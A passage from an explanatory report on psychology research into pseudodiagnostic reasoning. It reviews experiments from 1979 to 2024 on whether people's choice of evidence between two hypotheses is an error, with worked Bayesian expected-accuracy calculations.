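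The students still preferred the column despite the warning. But row choices were more common than in most of the group's earlier studies, and Doherty and colleagues accepted that the false assumption may have caused some of the earlier errors. Among students who named the right answer, those who had chosen the column gave it an average probability of 68.5%, and those who had chosen the row gave it 68.3%. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, a complete ratio in these problems supported a probability of only 57% to 59%, so even students who had found the right evidence seem to have overestimated its strength.

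The second experiment replaced percentages with plain statements, and here the column was the best choice. For example, a tree with reddish, oval leaves is either a Canadian or an American birch, and Canadian birches have oval leaves. If at least one of the two features distinguishes the species, asking about the leaf colour of Canadian birches will identify the tree. The tree is Canadian if Canadian birches also have reddish leaves, and American if they don't. Asking about the leaf shape of American birches may not identify it. The 96 students chose the column in 607 of 768 cases, which is equally consistent with good reasoning and with a habit of staying with one hypothesis.

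In the remaining three experiments, the students already knew that the creature was a Glom and had to pick the percentages that would best convince a colleague. This should have helped if uncertainty had been overloading them, but most still formed no complete pair. In the third experiment, the most common choice was to select only percentages for Gloms. Students did somewhat better if they had first seen a feature that 85% of Gloms and 88% of Fizos had. Of these students, 30% formed the maximum of two complete pairs, about twice the rate among students who had first seen a feature whose percentages differed widely.

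In the fifth experiment, 62 students saw all the percentages for four features: 85%, 92%, 41% and 75% for Gloms, and 35%, 68%, 7% and 68% for Fizos. They chose any four of the eight. Half chose no complete pair of percentages for any feature. The most common selection, made by 18 students, was the three highest Glom figures and the 7% for Fizos, which pairs with the Glom figure they left out. Evidently, displaying both likelihoods is not enough to make people choose pairs if they can still pick the figures one at a time. But these 18 students did include a Fizo figure, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people consider only one hypothesis. They may have picked the numbers that looked most impressive, since their task was to persuade someone. Students who did choose pairs usually chose the strongest ones, and nobody chose the weakest.

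It may be easier to change how people receive information than how they think, if they reason well when shown the comparison directly. Klayman and Brown (1993) had students learn about two illnesses from individual cases. Students who studied both illnesses together were more likely than those who studied them separately to treat a symptom's frequency in one illness as relevant to the other. Clinical experience often resembles separate study. Doherty and colleagues cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's example of a professional who claims to recognise child abusers after working with 50 of them. That work provides no information about how often people who have never abused a child show the same signs.

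## Is the usual choice an error? The dispute from 1997 to 2024

For nearly two decades researchers took for granted that people should choose the row, and mostly argued about why they didn't. In 1997 Feeney and colleagues argued that, once people have an anchor value, the best choice depends on how common they already believe each feature is.

### Rare and relevant features

Suppose the sister's car has a radio and a top speed of over 165 miles per hour. In a preliminary survey, students guessed that 92% of cars have a radio and that 6% can go that fast. Someone who learns that most car Xs have a radio gains little by asking about radios in car Ys, since nearly all cars have one. But if most car Xs can exceed 165 miles per hour, that is good evidence for X even without the figure for Y, because such cars are rare.

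In the 1997 experiment, 96 students worked through four problems that used plain statements, such as "model X cars have a radio", instead of percentages. They asked for a second fact about X in 66% of cases when the first feature was common and in about 50% when it was rare. Their ratings of how useful each question would be did not change in the same way, so Feeney and colleagues suspected that rarity influenced their choices without their noticing. Half of the students also read that one question would settle the matter whatever the answer. Only the second fact about X could do that, but students who had read this and started with a rare feature asked for it only 48% of the time.

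In *A Rarity Heuristic for Hypothesis Testing*, Feeney, Evans and Venn (2000) reintroduced the percentages, telling 187 students that either 10% or 80% of Xs had the first feature. The students chose the row 47% of the time after seeing 10% and 43% after seeing 80%, although calculation should have made them keener to check Y when the figure for a rare feature was surprisingly high. Another 104 students learned that both models were sports cars, which made a high top speed unremarkable, but rarity still reduced column choices. Feeney and colleagues concluded that people follow a fairly rigid rule of thumb that rare features are informative.

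Besides rarity, relevance influences the choice. In *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning*, Villejoubert and Vallee-Tourangeau (2012) varied how relevant the first feature was and found that this determined whether people chose the row. This fits the earlier finding that car buyers compare two cars on the quality they care about most.

The 1997 paper also suggested that someone who learns that 95% of Xs exceed 165 miles per hour should look up the figure for Ys, which will probably be much lower. But a person who expects a much lower figure already has good reason to answer X, and seeing that figure would not change the answer. The debate still lacked the point that, for someone who only has to name the car, looking up a figure is worthwhile only if it might change the answer.

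### The chance of naming the right answer

Crupi and colleagues built their 2009 analysis on this idea. They accepted Bayes' theorem and did not suggest that participants had misunderstood the task. They assumed that the participant only wants to name the true hypothesis, so a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. The value of an extra percentage is then how much it raises expected accuracy, the average probability that the final answer is right.

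The analysis assumes that the participant believes four things. The percentages in the table do not affect the prior odds. The two features are independent within each island, so their likelihoods multiply. Each unknown percentage is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its average is 50%. Learning one percentage does not change what the participant should expect the others to be.

Suppose that the explorer knows only that a share *a* of Coral pots have wide mouths. Using 50% for the unknown figures, the probability that a Coral pot has both features is *a* × ½, and the probability that a Shell pot has both is ½ × ½ = ¼. With equal prior odds,

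P(Coral) = (*a* × ½) / (*a* × ½ + ¼) = *a* / (*a* + ½)

An anchor of 65% therefore makes Coral 57% probable. Doherty and colleagues argued in 1979 that nobody could revise the odds without knowing both likelihoods of the same datum. Under these assumptions, however, one likelihood is enough to make Coral the better answer.

The explorer can now look up one more figure. If it is the column figure, *c*, the explorer compares *a* × *c* for Coral with ¼ for Shell, and with a 65% anchor should switch to Shell if *c* is below about 38%. If it is the row figure, *r*, the explorer compares *a* × ½ with *r* × ½ and should switch if *r* is above 65%. Either figure can change the answer, but a low column figure can raise the probability of Shell further than a high row figure can. The probability rises to 79% if only 10% of Coral pots have curved handles, but only to 58% if 90% of Shell pots have wide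 mouths.

To get the expected accuracy, take the larger of the two sides of the comparison for every possible value of the new figure, average these, and divide by the total for both islands, which is *a*/2 + ¼. For the row, the larger of *a* and *r* is *a* whenever *r* is smaller, which happens with probability *a*. Otherwise it is *r*, which then averages (1 + *a*)/2. The overall average is (1 + *a*²)/2, and the expected accuracy works out as

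Row: (1 + *a*²) / (2*a* + 1)

The same method gives, for anchors of at least 25%,

Column: (2*a* + 1/(8*a*)) / (2*a* + 1)

These formulas reproduce the gains that Crupi and colleagues report for anchors of 35% and 65%. The last line of the table applies them to the 84% anchor that Kern and Doherty gave their medical students.

| Anchor value | No further figure | Column | Row or diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
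| 35% | 58.8% | 62.2% (gain .034) | 66.0% (gain .072) |
| 65% | 56.5% | 64.9% (gain .084) | 61.8% (gain .053) |
| 84% | 62.7% | 68.2% (gain .056) | 63.6% (gain .010) |

The row and the diagonal tie because both give one of the two Shell figures. The probability that a Shell pot has both features is the product of those two figures, so if one of them has to be set at 50%, it doesn't matter which. Completing a likelihood ratio has no special value for someone who only wants to name the right island.

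The best choice therefore changes at an anchor of 50%, which matches the switch from column to row that Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan found in 1993. According to Crupi and colleagues, 57% of participants in that study made the best choice when the anchor was 35%. The medical students also look better by this standard, because the figure most of them did not choose would have improved their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

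Other results fit the analysis less well. In a 1988 study by Wolf, Gruppen and Billi, 58% of young doctors chose the row with an anchor of 58%, although the column was slightly better (a gain of .099 against .082). The tie between row and diagonal is a bigger problem for the analysis as a description of how people think, because people maximising expected accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to the other. But in the 1993 problem with the 65% anchor, 28% chose the row and 13% the diagonal. In the 2000 experiments on rarity, the row accounted for 28% to 47% of choices, depending on the condition, and the diagonal for at most 13%. Many participants apparently saw some point in comparing the two cars on the same feature, or at least preferred not to change both the car and the feature at once.

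Crupi and colleagues do not claim that people carry out these calculations. They note that a simple habit of asking about whichever hypothesis currently seems more likely would lead to much the same choices. Mynatt and colleagues had given a similar explanation for the supposed error, so the choices alone cannot show whether people were reasoning well or had a limited habit that happened to suit the task. Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, call the original verdict a case of "norm misapplication". In their view, the experimenters had the right theory of probability but drew the wrong conclusion from it about what people should choose.

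### Choosing two percentages from four

The 1979 participants had no anchor value, so the 2009 analysis doesn't apply to them directly. The calculation below is this report's own extension of that analysis. It keeps the same four assumptions, gives the islands equal numbers of pots, and has the explorer choose two figures before seeing either.

With a row, the explorer sees one figure for each island and names the island with the larger one. The larger of two independent, uniformly distributed numbers averages 2/3. The unseen feature contributes a factor of ½ for either island, which reduces this to 1/3. The total for the two islands is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the expected accuracy is (1/3) / (1/2), or 66.7%. The diagonal gives the same result.

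With a column, the explorer multiplies the two Coral figures and names Coral if the product is above ¼. The product is below ¼ with probability ¼ + ¼ ln 4, or about 0.597. In those cases the explorer names Shell, which contributes 0.597 × ¼ = 0.149 to the average. The other cases contribute the integral of −*p* ln *p* from ¼ to 1, which is 0.191. The sum is 0.340, and dividing by ½ gives an expected accuracy of 68.0%.

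A column is thus slightly better than a row, but the difference is small. A guess with no figures is right 50% of the time, and all four figures would raise this only to 74.1%. An explorer who could read the first figure before choosing the second would do best by staying with the same island if the first figure was above 50% and otherwise asking about the other island, and would then be right 68.9% of the time. With the unequal numbers of pots that Bond and colleagues report for 1979, the choice hardly matters, because no pair of figures would improve on always answering "Coral" by more than 0.6 percentage points.

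The two Coral figures in the 1981 booklet, 61% and 52%, multiply to 0.317 and make Coral 56% probable. The Shell figures, 66% and 58%, make Shell 60% probable. Two explorers who phoned different museums would still give opposite answers, but each would have a reason for a weak preference. Under these assumptions, it is too strong to call their information worthless, though the information doesn't justify much confidence.

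People's choices in this format vary too much to match any single rule. Girotto, Evans and Legrenzi found in 1996 that 58% of participants chose a row in the car problem with no anchor. Tsiourpas and colleagues found 44% and 28% in their two versions of that problem.

### When a feature is common on both islands

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a Coral figure provides no information about the corresponding Shell figure. Crupi and colleagues defend it with the principle of indifference, under which a person with no relevant knowledge should treat all possibilities as equally likely. They also point out that the experimenters chose abstract materials to create this ignorance. But someone who knows nothing about either island might still expect neighbouring potteries to make similar pots.

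Suppose that the two islands' figures for any feature always differ by ten percentage points, that either island is equally likely to have the higher one, and that the explorer has no idea how common the feature is in general. If 65% of Coral pots have wide mouths, the Shell figure is either 55% or 75%, which averages 65%, so the anchor leaves the probability of Coral at 50%. Learning that 52% of Coral pots have curved handles doesn't help, because the Shell figure for handles is then 42% or 62%, which again averages 52%. The diagonal is useless for the same reason. Only the row shows which island has the higher figure. It raises expected accuracy to 53.8%, so the 1979 verdict is correct in this case, though the gain is small.

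The booklet's own figures look like this, differing between the islands by only five and six points. The students in 1981 who had to peel a third sticker saw at least one of these pairs on the first problem and could have learned from it that the islands were similar. Their later move towards rows might then have been a sensible response to what they had learned about the pottery, rather than a sign that they had grasped a principle of probability.

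A column becomes informative again if the explorer has something to compare it with. If only 20% of pots in the whole region have curved handles, a figure of 52% on Coral is evidence for Coral. The uniform and independent figures in the 2009 analysis in effect provide such a benchmark, because they set the expected Shell figure for every feature at 50%. For familiar things such as cars and houses, people's beliefs about how rare a feature is provide a more realistic benchmark. Whether a column choice is sensible therefore depends on how common the participant believes the features are in general, which can't be inferred from the choice alone.

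Feeney, Evans and Venn asked people about such beliefs in a 2008 paper, and the answers varied widely. For features meant to be common, the average figure participants expected in the row ranged from 49% to 92% across four stories. Crupi and colleagues object that each story would need its own model, including assumptions about how features go together, since streets where many houses have swimming pools probably also have many garages. The objection also weakens their own case somewhat, because everyone has some idea of how often illnesses cause a fever, even though nobody had encountered disease A or disease B.

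### Reducing uncertainty or naming the right island

Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter replied to the 2009 analysis in 2010. They considered the whole interval of posterior probabilities that the known figures allow, instead of filling in the unknown figures with an average. Suppose again that the islands are equally likely and that 65% of Coral pots have wide mouths. Based on the mouth alone, the probability that the pot is from Coral ranges from 39%, if all Shell pots have wide mouths, to 100%, if none do. Completing the row reduces this interval to a single value. The column choice, learning that 52% of Coral pots have curved handles, widens the interval to between 25% and 100% when both features are taken into account. The diagonal choice widens it to between 0% and 100%. Tweney and colleagues concluded that column and diagonal choices increase uncertainty and really are pseudodiagnostic.

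Reducing uncertainty in this sense is a different goal from naming the right island. Someone who has to report how strongly the wide mouth favours Coral needs the row, and no assumption about averages can replace it. To name an island, they need the figure most likely to correct a wrong answer. These goals can conflict. Under the 2009 assumptions, the column choice that widens the interval also raises expected accuracy from 56.5% to 64.9%. Participants in the pot task had to name an island, which favours treating accuracy as the goal. But Doherty and his colleagues also objected to people drawing conclusions from evidence whose strength they could not know, and the interval shows how little participants knew about that strength.

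The interval argument also depends on when the second feature is included in the calculation. The explorer knows from the start that the pot has a curved handle. If both features count throughout, the interval with the anchor alone is already 0% to 100%. Completing the row for wide mouths doesn't narrow it, because the unknown figures for handles could outweigh any difference in mouths. Completing the column narrows it to between 25% and 100%. The row is therefore the better choice only if the explorer is entitled to ignore the handle.

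Crupi and Girotto wrote in 2014 that the reply had not tried to revive the old interpretation in its original form, and that all parties now judged that form inadequate. This makes the two sides sound closer than they were. Tweney and colleagues had changed their argument, but they still held that the row was the diagnostic choice and presented their analysis as support for the original interpretation of the experiments.

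In their 2013 workshop talk, Bond and colleagues proposed a third standard based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Their rule is to set unknown percentages to 50% and then ask about the hypothesis with the largest expected number of matching cases. In their computer simulations, following this rule identified the right hypothesis more often than completing a pair did. But in a web experiment with 150 people, choices in the simplest problems did not follow the rule overall. They followed it only when the anchor belonged to the first hypothesis on the page, which suggests that layout caused part of the usual result.

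### Searching without seeing percentages

In the 2009 analysis, the best choice depends on the anchor, so a researcher who shows people a number also affects which answer is right. In *Pseudodiagnosticity and preference hierarchy in a search-only inference paradigm* (2024; online 2023), Anderson and Doherty asked participants to choose which pieces of information they wanted, but never gave them the percentages. In an earlier kind of problem, people might learn that 70% of genuine paintings are landscapes and then ask what share of genuine paintings are watercolours, instead of what share of fakes are landscapes. Anderson and Doherty wanted to know whether this preference comes from the way people search or from their reaction to a figure such as 70%.

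People still tended to prefer information about the same hypothesis, in both their first and second choices. These participants had seen no figure that made one hypothesis look likely, so a high anchor can't be the whole explanation. The result also counts against the idea that people choose columns only because they have worked out what a particular number implies. It limits Mynatt and colleagues' claim that a high anchor draws attention to a hypothesis by making it seem true, although people might still focus on whichever hypothesis they read about first.

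The experiments are weaker evidence on whether the preference is an error. *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions* (Anderson and Doherty, 2023), a conference summary of three such studies, describes the task as avoiding the existing controversies over method and interpretation. The task does avoid the dependence on the anchor. But participants must choose a pair of figures before seeing either, like the explorer choosing two from four. A column is then slightly better if the figures are uniform and independent, and useless if a feature's frequency is unknown but similar under both hypotheses. Hiding the percentages doesn't show which of these conditions the participants believed held.

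According to the same summary, individuals were somewhat consistent in their choices, with some preferring diagnostic information and others non-diagnostic information. An overall preference for one hypothesis may therefore come from a mixture of people with different habits, including some who regularly compare the two hypotheses. That is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, made in 1993, that people can think about only one hypothesis at a time.
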